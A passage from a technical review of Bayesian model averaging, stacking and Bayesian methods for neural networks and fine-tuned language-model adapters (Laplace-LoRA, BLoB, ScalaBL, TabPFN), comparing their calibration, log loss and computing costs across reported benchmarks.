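The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero in every row, but a wider prior puts less probability near 1.0, which lowers the average likelihood. This reduction cancels within the larger model, because it scales the whole posterior density equally, but not in a comparison with a model that lacks the coefficient. With d extra coefficients, making each of their priors ten times as wide divides the larger model's marginal likelihood by about 10ᵈ. A completely flat prior has no finite total, so it gives the larger model no definite weight.

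An analyst who picks a very wide prior to be neutral therefore ends up strongly favouring the smaller model. In their rejoinder to Draper and the other commentators, Hoeting and colleagues advise a prior that is fairly flat where the likelihood is substantial and not much wider. One default is the unit information prior, a Gaussian that carries as much information as a single observation and leads to the BIC approximation. Critics consider it too favourable to simple models, and Hoeting and colleagues cite examples from sociology where it is clearly too wide. They also suggest estimating the prior variance from the data, as ridge regression effectively does. That estimate is itself uncertain in small samples, as the studies of tuned penalties found.

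### Domingos's experiments and Minka's reply

Machine-learning researchers often combine several classifiers by voting. In bagging, for example, each classifier is trained on its own random resample of the data, and all votes count equally. If voting works because it allows for uncertainty about which classifier is right, then weighting each vote by the classifier's posterior probability should work better than equal weighting.

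Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, tested Bayesian averaging on classifiers made of if-then rules. When he combined rule sets learned from different parts of the training data, it was less accurate than simpler methods. When he averaged over every possible rule for trading foreign exchange, the result was typically the same as from the single best rule, even though the data were noisy and the samples small to medium-sized. The weights were so unequal that often only one model had any effect. Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, again found that Bayesian averaging had consistently higher error rates than bagging and partitioning, another simple way to combine models. He attributed this to Bayesian averaging's marked tendency to overfit.

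Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, show how such unequal weights arise. A common approach assumes that a classifier would be right every time if a random fraction ε of the labels had not been corrupted. A classifier that gets r of n training cases right then has the likelihood

(1 − ε)ʳ εⁿ⁻ʳ

With 100 cases, and with ε set to each classifier's own error rate, a classifier that is 95% accurate gets 17 times the weight of one that is 94% accurate, though it classifies only one more case correctly. With 1,000 cases and the same accuracies, the factor would be about two trillion. This formula also scores each classifier as fitted, without averaging over a prior, so it lacks the marginal likelihood's penalty for flexibility, and a rule set that has memorised its training cases gets the maximum score.

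Averaging of this type has theoretical support. *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting* (Freund et al.) shows that averaging classifiers, with weights that fall exponentially as training error rises, gives much more stable predictions than choosing the single best one. This is compatible with Domingos's findings, which mainly compared Bayesian averaging with other ways of combining classifiers.

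Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were to be expected. A model's posterior weight is the probability that it generated all the data, assuming that exactly one of the models did. The weights stay spread out only while the models fit the data about equally well. Minka's example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a classifier that assigns the points inside it to "o". An equal vote of the three is always right. As the training set grows, Bayesian averaging shifts its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls.

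Minka would fix this by keeping the Bayesian method but making each candidate a weighted combination of classifiers. Monteith and colleagues tried this with ten decision trees, using 59,049 sets of voting weights as the candidates. The table gives average accuracy on 50 datasets, measured by ten-fold cross-validation.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging | 82.8% |
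| Boosting | 83.6% |
| Bayesian averaging over trees | 81.6% |
| Bayesian averaging over combinations of trees | 83.9% |

Boosting trains each new tree with more emphasis on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The ranking of the methods is consistent with Minka's argument, but two datasets account for about 70% of the gap between bagging and Bayesian averaging over trees. On one of them, a yeast protein dataset, accuracy was 31% with Bayesian averaging and 60% with bagging. The two methods had similar accuracy on most of the other datasets. Monteith and colleagues, like Domingos, measure accuracy rather than calibration.

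### Stacking when no listed model is true

Unequal weights can make probabilities worse even if every model on the list is calibrated. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and each is present in half of all cases. The event has probability 0.1 if neither is present, 0.5 if one is and 0.9 if both are. Model 1 uses only the first feature and predicts 0.7 if it is present and 0.3 if it is absent. Model 2 does the same with the second feature. Both models are calibrated. Cases without the first feature, for example, have an average risk of (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3, which matches Model 1's prediction.

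The models disagree only about cases with exactly one feature, and in the long run they predict those cases equally well. Each such case in the training set multiplies the odds for model 1 by either 0.7/0.3 or 0.3/0.7, depending on the outcome. If there are 50 of these cases, and 27 favour model 1 while 23 favour model 2, the odds for model 1 are 30 to 1. Chance alone produces a split at least this uneven in about two thirds of training sets of this kind. The posterior then gives one model more than 96% of the weight, although the other is just as good.

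Stacking chooses the weights by predictive performance instead. The analyst removes one case at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₋ᵢ, Mₖ) that model k gives to the outcome of the removed case. The stacking weights are the non-negative numbers wₖ, summing to one, that maximise

Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

The logarithm applies to the mixture as a whole, so a model can get weight if it predicts well where the others predict badly. Older versions of stacking combined point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended the method to whole predictive distributions. In the example with two features, each weight approaches one half as the data accumulate.

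| Prediction | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Calibration term | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 or model 2 alone | 0.3 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| Equal mixture | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.567 |
| One model with both features | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.509 |

The mixture has a better Brier score and log loss than either model alone, but it is less well calibrated. When it predicts 0.7, the event happens 90% of the time, so it is underconfident. Stacking is designed to improve the overall score, not calibration. A single model that includes both features does better on every measure. Yao and colleagues also prefer a larger model that contains the candidates, and they recommend stacking when building one takes too much work.

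Yao and colleagues compared the methods in simulated linear regressions with 15 predictors, scoring each method by the probability density it gave to new outcomes. When each candidate model had only one predictor, so that none was true, stacking did best at nearly every sample size. In a second comparison, the candidates contained the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so that the largest model was true. With plenty of data, most methods identified it, but Bayesian model averaging did not. They attribute this to the parameter priors, which were wide compared with the true coefficients and so penalised the larger models.

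Clarke, in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, reports that Bayesian model averaging is never worse than stacking when the true model is among the candidates, provided that the noise is similar in size to the coefficients and predictors. The simulation by Yao and colleagues shows how much that advantage depends on suitable priors. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends stacking in the social sciences because the true model is rarely among the candidates there.

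Posterior weights are also sensitive to duplicates. If an analyst adds a second copy of a model and gives every entry the same prior probability, that model's share of the prior doubles relative to each of the others. Near-copies, such as regressions that use weight in place of body mass index, have a similar effect. Stacking weights avoid this problem because a copy adds no new mixtures.

Stacking has its own difficulty with small samples because it estimates the weights from the same few cases used to fit the models. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in the smallest samples of the simulation where the true model was among the candidates. They approximate the leave-one-out probabilities from a single fit of each model to avoid refitting it for every case, but this approximation was poor with fewer than five cases per parameter.

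## Does marginalising help neural networks and fine-tuned language models?

A neural network is a single model, but its posterior can contain many different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Averaging over them resembles averaging over a list of models, except that nobody can list them all. Researchers have to approximate the posterior, so a poor result may come from the approximation rather than from marginalisation itself.

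### Approximating an integral over millions of weights

A network's logits are nonlinear functions of its weights, so the integral over the weights does not reduce to one over a single logit as it does in logistic regression. Trying every combination of weights is also infeasible, because with 6 million weights, even two values of each would take 2^6,000,000 evaluations. The posterior also has many peaks. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of 50 doesn't change any prediction, so each solution has 50! equivalent copies, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. These copies are harmless because they make the same predictions, but other peaks give different predictions for new cases.

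Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact answer. It treats the weights θ as the position of a particle sliding over an energy surface E(θ), the negative log of prior times likelihood. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average prediction over the visited points converges to the marginalised prediction. Each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so the method is extremely slow.

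Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions q, usually Gaussians that treat every weight as independent, and maximises

E_q[ln p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term is larger for weights that fit the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Together they equal ln p(D) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, so maximising them selects the member of the family with the smallest divergence. This approximation usually covers one peak of the posterior and is often too narrow. Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best independent Gaussian gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If a case's logit is the sum of the two weights, its variance is 3.8 under the posterior but only 0.38 under the approximation. With a mean logit of 3, MacKay's formula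 gives a probability of 0.87 using the posterior variance and 0.94 using the approximate one.

A Laplace approximation also covers one peak, but it takes the width from the curvature there and can keep some of the correlations. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that leaving it on at test time and averaging several random passes amounts to a rough form of variational inference. But the user picks the dropout rate, so the spread of the predictions may not shrink as data accumulate. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. The networks tend to reach different peaks, so the ensemble captures differences between peaks but ignores the width of each one. It also gives every network equal weight, whatever its posterior probability.

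### Near-exact averaging for image and text networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) is the historical reference point for accurate averaging. It used 512 specialised processors to run HMC for a 20-layer image network trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Each posterior sample took 70,248 steps. Three separate runs gave 720 usable samples and required computation equal to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The aim was to set a standard for judging methods that need less computation, not to propose a practical method.

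The table gives their results on the CIFAR-10 test images. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between a method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images. In the HMC row, the distance is between one run and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
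| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |

Stochastic gradient sampling is similar to HMC but needs less computation, because it computes each gradient from a small batch of data and skips the correction step. HMC had the best accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative). The single network had the worst ECE on all three datasets, while the other methods had similar ECEs. On CIFAR-10 the single network was very overconfident and the averaged predictions were slightly underconfident.

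Averaging improved accuracy by six percentage points here, whereas in binary logistic regression with a Laplace approximation it cannot change accuracy. The individual samples were often overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the correct class was nearly 1 in some samples and nearly 0 in others. If seven samples out of ten give 0.99 and three give 0.01, the average is a moderate 0.70. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is why the width of the prior had little effect, since a wider prior makes each sample more confident without making the average more confident.

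The comparison does not show how much of the gain in log loss requires averaging, because the baselines did not include a recalibrated single network. The networks were also trained without data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the images, because random copies do not fit the definition of a likelihood. Augmentation normally raises accuracy, so the single network was a weaker baseline than most practitioners would use. HMC may not have fully converged, since its separate runs explored different regions of the weights, although their predictions agreed well.

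### Laplace-LoRA, step by step

Fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred examples is a more typical small-sample problem today. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that averaging is more useful in fine-tuning than in pre-training, because large pre-trained models are already fairly well calibrated, while fine-tuning often makes them overconfident and uses far less data and computation.

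Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the adapters have about 6 million weights, which is more than 9,000 per example for a training set of 640 examples. To turn the language model into a classifier, Yang and colleagues take its logits for the possible answers to a question, such as the letters A to D, and apply the softmax only to those.

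Laplace-LoRA first fine-tunes the model as usual to get a point estimate θ̂ of the adapter weights, then estimates the curvature around θ̂. A full curvature matrix would have 6 million rows and columns, so the method treats each layer separately and approximates its block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. One of these is still about as large as the original weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues store only a low-rank version of it. Adding the prior's precision λ to the approximate curvature and inverting the result gives the posterior covariance Σ.

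The method then replaces the network by its linear approximation around θ̂. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of a new case's logits with respect to the adapter weights. The logits now have a Gaussian distribution with

mean f(x, θ̂) and covariance Λ = JΣJᵀ

This is the same calculation as xᵀΣx in logistic regression, with derivatives in place of features. Finally, the method averages the softmax probabilities over random draws from this Gaussian. Yang and colleagues also tried the multi-class version of MacKay's formula, which did considerably worse. They suspect this is because it ignores the covariance between logits.

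They choose λ by maximising the approximate marginal likelihood of the training data. Unlike temperature scaling, this needs no held-out labels, which helps when labels are scarce.

### Other ways to average over an adapter

*BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, learns the uncertainty during fine-tuning instead of adding it afterwards. It uses variational inference to learn a mean and a variance for each entry of A, but only a single value for each entry of B. Each training step draws a random A, and a prediction usually averages over ten draws. A multiplier scales the penalty for moving away from the prior, so the fitted distribution need not approximate the posterior under that prior.

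The extra variances add about 40% to the number of trained parameters. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this with a method called ScalaBL. They write the adapted matrix as

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

and treat only the vector s as random. At rank 8, s has eight entries, so each adapted matrix needs 16 additional numbers, a mean and a variance for each entry. For a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family this comes to 912 numbers, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. But the posterior can then vary in only eight directions per matrix, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the adapter.

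In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained adapter, without training it further. They search for the largest amount of noise that keeps performance within a set tolerance, and prove that, under mild conditions, this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference. The outcome of the search depends on the tolerance and on the data used to check performance.

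BLoB and ScalaBL change how the adapter is trained, so any improvement may come partly from a better central estimate. Laplace-LoRA and training-free Bayesianization keep the adapter from ordinary fine-tuning, so they are cleaner tests of averaging.

### Winogrande with 160 to 10,234 examples

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, June 2026) compares these methods in a shared framework. Its most relevant experiment uses Winogrande, a common-sense task in which the model chooses which of two candidates fills the blank in a sentence. Winogrande has nested training sets of 160, 640, 2,558 and 10,234 examples and one test set of 1,267. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over four training runs.

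| Method | ECE, 160 examples | ECE, 2,558 | ECE, 10,234 | Log loss, 160 examples | Log loss, 2,558 | Log loss, 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.264 | 0.170 | 0.053 | 3.03 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Point estimate, temperature-scaled | 0.132 | 0.103 | 0.058 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.261 | 0.162 | 0.053 | 2.99 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.252 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
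| Laplace-LoRA | 0.177 | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 2.06 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

With 160 examples, the point estimate was right on 72% of the test questions, but its log loss was 3.03. If nearly all of that loss came from the 28% it got wrong, it gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 45,000 on a typical missed question. Laplace-LoRA used the same adapter and had almost the same accuracy, but its log loss was 0.65. This is strong evidence that averaging can correct extreme overconfidence. The ensemble barely helped, which suggests that its ten adapters made many of the same mistakes with similar confidence.

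None of these results is good in absolute terms. Always giving both answers a probability of one half produces a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With 160 examples, BLoB and ScalaBL had a higher log loss than that, even though they were right 73 to 74% of the time. BLoB had the best Brier score of all the methods, 0.195 on the scale used for the earlier examples, where constant predictions of one half score 0.25. A small number of confident errors would explain why BLoB did better than constant predictions on the Brier score but worse on log loss.

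With 10,234 examples, the methods' results had nearly converged. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.02 on a test set of this size, so Laplace-LoRA and ScalaBL, both at 0.023, had little room to improve. ScalaBL now had the worst log loss, and its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 85.9% for the point estimate.

Samplawski and colleagues (2026) conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful with small training sets. But the smaller sets were also repeated more often. Every run lasted 5,000 steps of four examples, so the model was trained on each example 125 times in the 160-example set and about twice in the 10,234-example set. Heavy repetition encourages memorisation, so stopping earlier might have reduced the overconfidence on the small sets. Stronger weight decay might also have helped. The benchmark included only one strength, which lowered the ECE with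 160 examples from 0.264 to 0.259.

The results for the smallest model in the benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B, show why ECE should be read alongside another measure. With 640 training examples, BLoB had an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.401 for the point estimate. But its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than guessing, compared with 57.4% for the point estimate. Like the base-rate forecaster in the earlier example, BLoB was well calibrated but could not tell the classes apart.

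### Temperature scaling as a rival

Temperature scaling gave the best log loss on Winogrande with 160 training examples, but the setup was unrealistic. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out examples, 188 times as many as they used to train the adapter. Someone with that many labels would use most of them for fine-tuning. Fitting a single temperature may take far fewer examples, as in the experiment on typed decisions, but the Winogrande results do not show whether it does.

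Temperature scaling may also have been at a disadvantage, because the held-out cases used to fit the temperature may have been easier than the test cases. They came from Winogrande's extra-large training set. With the largest training set, scaling made log loss and ECE slightly worse. A temperature fitted on 30,164 representative cases should hardly do harm, since a temperature of 1 would have left the predictions unchanged.

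The other common datasets allow a fairer comparison because their validation sets are smaller. ARC-Challenge has 1,119 multiple-choice science questions for training and 299 for validation. For Qwen3-8B, the point estimate had an ECE of 0.079 and a log loss of 0.83. With temperature scaling they were 0.028 and 0.28, and with BLoB they were 0.030 and 0.26. On OpenBookQA, which has 4,957 school-science questions for training, both methods had an ECE of 0.033 and a log loss of 0.22. The Bayesian methods were not trained on the validation questions, which would have given them somewhat more data.

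These datasets are poor tests of learning from few examples, because the model already answers most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 51% to 76% on Winogrande with 640 examples. Samplawski and colleagues describe Bayesian adaptation in such cases as a compute-intensive way to calibrate a model that has learned little new.

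The results were similar for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that accepts images, on two tasks with small training sets. The training examples were 1,681 yes-or-no questions about medical scans from SLAKE and 1,465 four-way questions about mathematical diagrams from MathVerse.

| Method | SLAKE, ECE | SLAKE, log loss | MathVerse, accuracy | MathVerse, ECE | MathVerse, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
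| Point estimate | 0.100 | 0.98 | 51% | 0.439 | 4.76 |
| Temperature-scaled | 0.032 | 0.27 | 51% | 0.097 | 1.14 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.109 | 0.32 | 51% | 0.069 | 1.11 |
| BLoB | 0.049 | 0.28 | 57% | 0.171 | 1.22 |
| ScalaBL | 0.037 | 0.27 | 58% | 0.153 | 1.07 |

ScalaBL had the best log loss on both tasks by a small margin. It was also more accurate on MathVerse, an improvement that temperature scaling cannot produce. Temperature scaling had the better ECE on both tasks. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) recommend collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature when the main goal is a calibrated classifier. They see a role for Bayesian methods when the base model contains little information about the task and there are few examples.

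Laplace-LoRA was erratic. With Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, it answered 88% of the questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.429. Only 12% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of the ECE, and most of it came from severe underconfidence.

### Active learning from ten labels

Posterior samples also show whether a prediction near one half comes from disagreement between plausible models. Suppose two samples assign one case probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and both assign another case 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both cases, but only a label for the first would help decide between the two models. A standard score for this disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It equals 0.49 nats for the first case and 0 for the second.

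Active learning uses such scores to choose which examples to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten randomly chosen labelled examples from a task they designed, matching a plotted curve to one of four formulas. They trained an adapter, scored 1,000 unlabelled examples, added labels for the ten highest-scoring ones, and repeated the process from a fresh adapter. Point estimates have no samples to compare, so they were scored by the entropy of the prediction.

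Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better log loss than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, perhaps because allowing so little variation is a useful constraint when data are scarce. BLoB did only about as well as dropout, though it had clearly beaten dropout on Winogrande. The paper's tentative explanation for Laplace-LoRA's poor result is that so few examples give a bad estimate of the curvature. This is a problem because the method's main attraction is that it needs no held-out labels, which is most useful when labels are scarce. Each method also chose its own training examples, so the experiment does not separate the effect of better averaging from that of better choices of what to label.

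With the full 10,000 training examples for the same task, the point estimate had a log loss of 0.092 and an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.102 and 0.011 for BLoB and 0.141 and 0.026 for ScalaBL. Averaging no longer improved log loss, though BLoB still had a lower ECE than the point estimate.

### Computing costs

Averaging adds computation mainly at prediction time. In the benchmark, BLoB, ScalaBL, training-free Bayesianization, dropout and the ensemble all ran the whole network ten times for each answer, while a temperature-scaled model ran it once. Training typically took 5 to 20 minutes per run. All methods used about the same amount of memory except Laplace-LoRA, whose memory use grew steeply with model size. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Samplawski and colleagues (2025) could not run Laplace-LoRA on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, even one question at a time.

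In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the training and answering times of several methods with those of ordinary LoRA on a Llama 2 model. With four samples per prediction, BLoB took 6.3 times as long to answer and their own method took 2.8 times as long. Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long, or 1.9 times if it covered only the last layer. Their method took 1.2 times as long to train, compared with three times for an ensemble of three adapters.

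### The gains that method papers report

Bayesian-LoRA, which Lin and colleagues published in January 2026, places a distribution over a small matrix behind each of the two adapter matrices and learns that distribution during fine-tuning. The abstract reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in log loss. The 84% comes from the 640-example version of Winogrande, where ECE was 0.308 for a point estimate without recalibration and 0.049 for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling alone reduced the point estimate's ECE to 0.128, and Bayesian-LoRA's ECE was 62% lower than that.

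The table compares all three on the six datasets that Lin and colleagues used with Llama 2.

| Dataset | ECE, point estimate | ECE, temperature-scaled | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | Log loss, point estimate | Log loss, temperature-scaled | Log loss, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.049 | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
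| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.057 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four datasets and a lower log loss on four, but both were lower only on OpenBookQA and BoolQ. On the small Winogrande set, where its ECE looks most impressive, its log loss was again worse than that of always predicting one half. Part of its advantage on the other datasets comes from accuracy, which was four percentage points higher than the point estimate's on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values and so reduces overconfidence without any averaging. Unless the baselines were also trained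 this way, label smoothing accounts for some of the difference too.

On competition mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA beat temperature scaling by much more. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, log loss was 2.17 for the point estimate, 1.96 after temperature scaling, 0.81 with Laplace-LoRA and 0.51 with Bayesian-LoRA. The log loss here covers the written reasoning as well as the final answer, so it does not measure a classifier's calibration in the usual sense.

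The ScalaBL paper has no temperature-scaled baseline, but it does show how calibration changes as the base model grows. On the small Winogrande set, the point estimate from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 0.201, compared with 0.079 for BLoB and 0.089 for ScalaBL. With 32 billion parameters, the three figures were 0.129, 0.075 and 0.109. On ARC-Easy, the larger model's point estimate had an ECE of 0.010, and neither Bayesian method improved on it. An ensemble of three adapters was often the best method at that size. More recently, *BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the effective rank of the adapter vary with the input and reports better calibration than earlier Bayesian adapters.

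## Can a network be trained to output the marginalised prediction directly?

Laplace-LoRA and competing methods approximate a posterior over one network's weights, then average predictions over it. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is instead trained to output the averaged prediction directly. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a very large number of artificial datasets. The trained network takes a whole training set and the features of a new case as input, and returns class probabilities in a single pass. Its weights stay fixed, so the user doesn't have to fit anything.

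### What the training produces

At each training step, a program draws a parameter setting θ from the prior, generates a small dataset from the model with that θ, and hides some of the labels. The network receives the labelled cases D and the features x of a case whose label is hidden, and outputs a probability q(y | x, D) for each possible label. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which is −ln q for the true label. The only requirement on the prior is that a program can sample datasets from it.

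The average loss over all these datasets is

L(q) = E[ −ln q(y | x, D) ]

Fix D and x, and average over y. Because the program generated θ, D and y together, the distribution of y given D and x is the marginalised prediction p(y | x, D). Any other prediction q has a higher expected log loss, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so

L(q) = E[ −Σ p ln p ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

where Σ runs over the possible labels. Only the divergence depends on the network, and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when q equals p. The best possible network therefore outputs the marginalised prediction for every dataset the prior can produce, although no training step computes a posterior or an integral. It is also calibrated over datasets drawn from that prior, by the calibration theorem.

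For a coin tossed three times, a list of four logits, one for each possible number of heads, can replace the neural network. The program draws the coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin four times, and looks up the logit for the number of heads in the first three tosses. If that logit gives a probability p and the fourth toss is y (1 for heads, 0 for tails), a gradient step adds a small multiple of y − p to the logit. Among coins that showed three heads, the fourth toss is heads 80% of the time. At p = 0.8, the upward steps (80% of them, each proportional to 0.2) balance the downward steps (20% of them, each proportional to 0.8), so the prediction settles there. The predictions for zero, one and two heads settle at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. All four match the formula (h + 1)/(n + 2) for h heads in n tosses.

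The training coins determine the prior. If the program draws their biases from the density 6θ(1 − θ) instead, the same procedure leads to the prediction (h + 2)/(n + 4), or 0.71 after three heads in three tosses.

Training can also stop too early or leave out some inputs. With only 200 training coins, about 50 would show three heads, and the frequency of heads on their fourth toss has a standard error of 0.06. The list also has no entry for 300 tosses. A neural network would return a probability for an input that long, but the proof does not cover that probability if training never included such inputs.

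### How close the first networks came

Müller and colleagues began with Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. When the outcome is continuous, their marginalised prediction has an exact formula. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and they got closer with more training datasets. When the smoothness and scale of the functions were also uncertain, no exact formula existed, but the network had a lower loss than the two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster.

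They then tested two PFNs on real data. They simplified 20 datasets to two equally common classes and drew 20 subsets from each, with 30 training cases and 70 test cases per subset. One PFN had a Gaussian process prior, and the other had a prior over neural networks that varied both the architecture and the weights, so it approximated Bayesian model averaging. The baselines included XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees.

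| Method | Mean rank on AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| PFN, neural network prior | 2.8 | 0.025 |
| XGBoost | 3.4 | 0.066 |
| PFN, Gaussian process prior | 3.8 | 0.067 |
| Bayesian neural network, variational | 5.0 | 0.089 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6.2 | 0.093 |
| Gaussian process | 5.3 | 0.095 |
| Logistic regression | 4.7 | 0.157 |
| CatBoost | 4.8 | 0.157 |

The choice of prior mattered a great deal, since the two PFNs differ by 0.042 in ECE, and the one with the Gaussian process prior did no better than XGBoost. Müller and colleagues had used six other real datasets to choose the range of architectures in the better prior. They computed the ECE with 100 bins. With that many bins, a perfectly calibrated model would normally have an ECE above 0.025 on the 1,400 test cases from one dataset. They probably pooled the test cases from all the datasets, which lets overconfidence on one dataset cancel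 underconfidence on another.

### TabPFN

TabPFN applies the idea to tables of data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a version for tables of up to 10,000 rows, 500 features and 10 classes. Its prior is a program that builds random causal graphs, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The program feeds random noise into the variables that have no causes and passes the values along the arrows, transforming them with small random neural networks, decision trees or steps that turn numbers into categories, and adding more noise. It then picks some variables as features and one as the label, distorts some features and deletes some values. Training used about 130 million such datasets and took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

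On 29 real classification datasets, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds and ranked cases better than any baseline, even after the baselines had four hours of tuning. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752 on AUC rescaled so that the worst method on each dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1. Training used 90% of each dataset and testing used the other 10%, so many of the training sets had far more than 30 cases. The main results were reported as AUC and accuracy, neither of which measures calibration.

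The size limits have since grown from 1,000 rows and 100 features in the first version to a million rows and 6,000 features in the newest, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. The newest version ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. On another benchmark, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on very large tables, and on tables where the test cases come from a later period or from groups absent from the training data. These comparisons use overall performance ratings, which do not isolate calibration.

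### Calibration against known risks

The most direct test of calibration is a simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026). It compares TabPFN-3.5 and two similar networks, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with logistic regression fitted using Firth's penalty and an intercept re-estimated so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number. Ebrahim generated the patient data, so he could compare predictions with true risks instead of yes-or-no outcomes. The 48 main scenarios had eight predictors, 200 to 3,000 training patients and event rates of 3, 10 or 30%. He registered the analysis plan before the main run.

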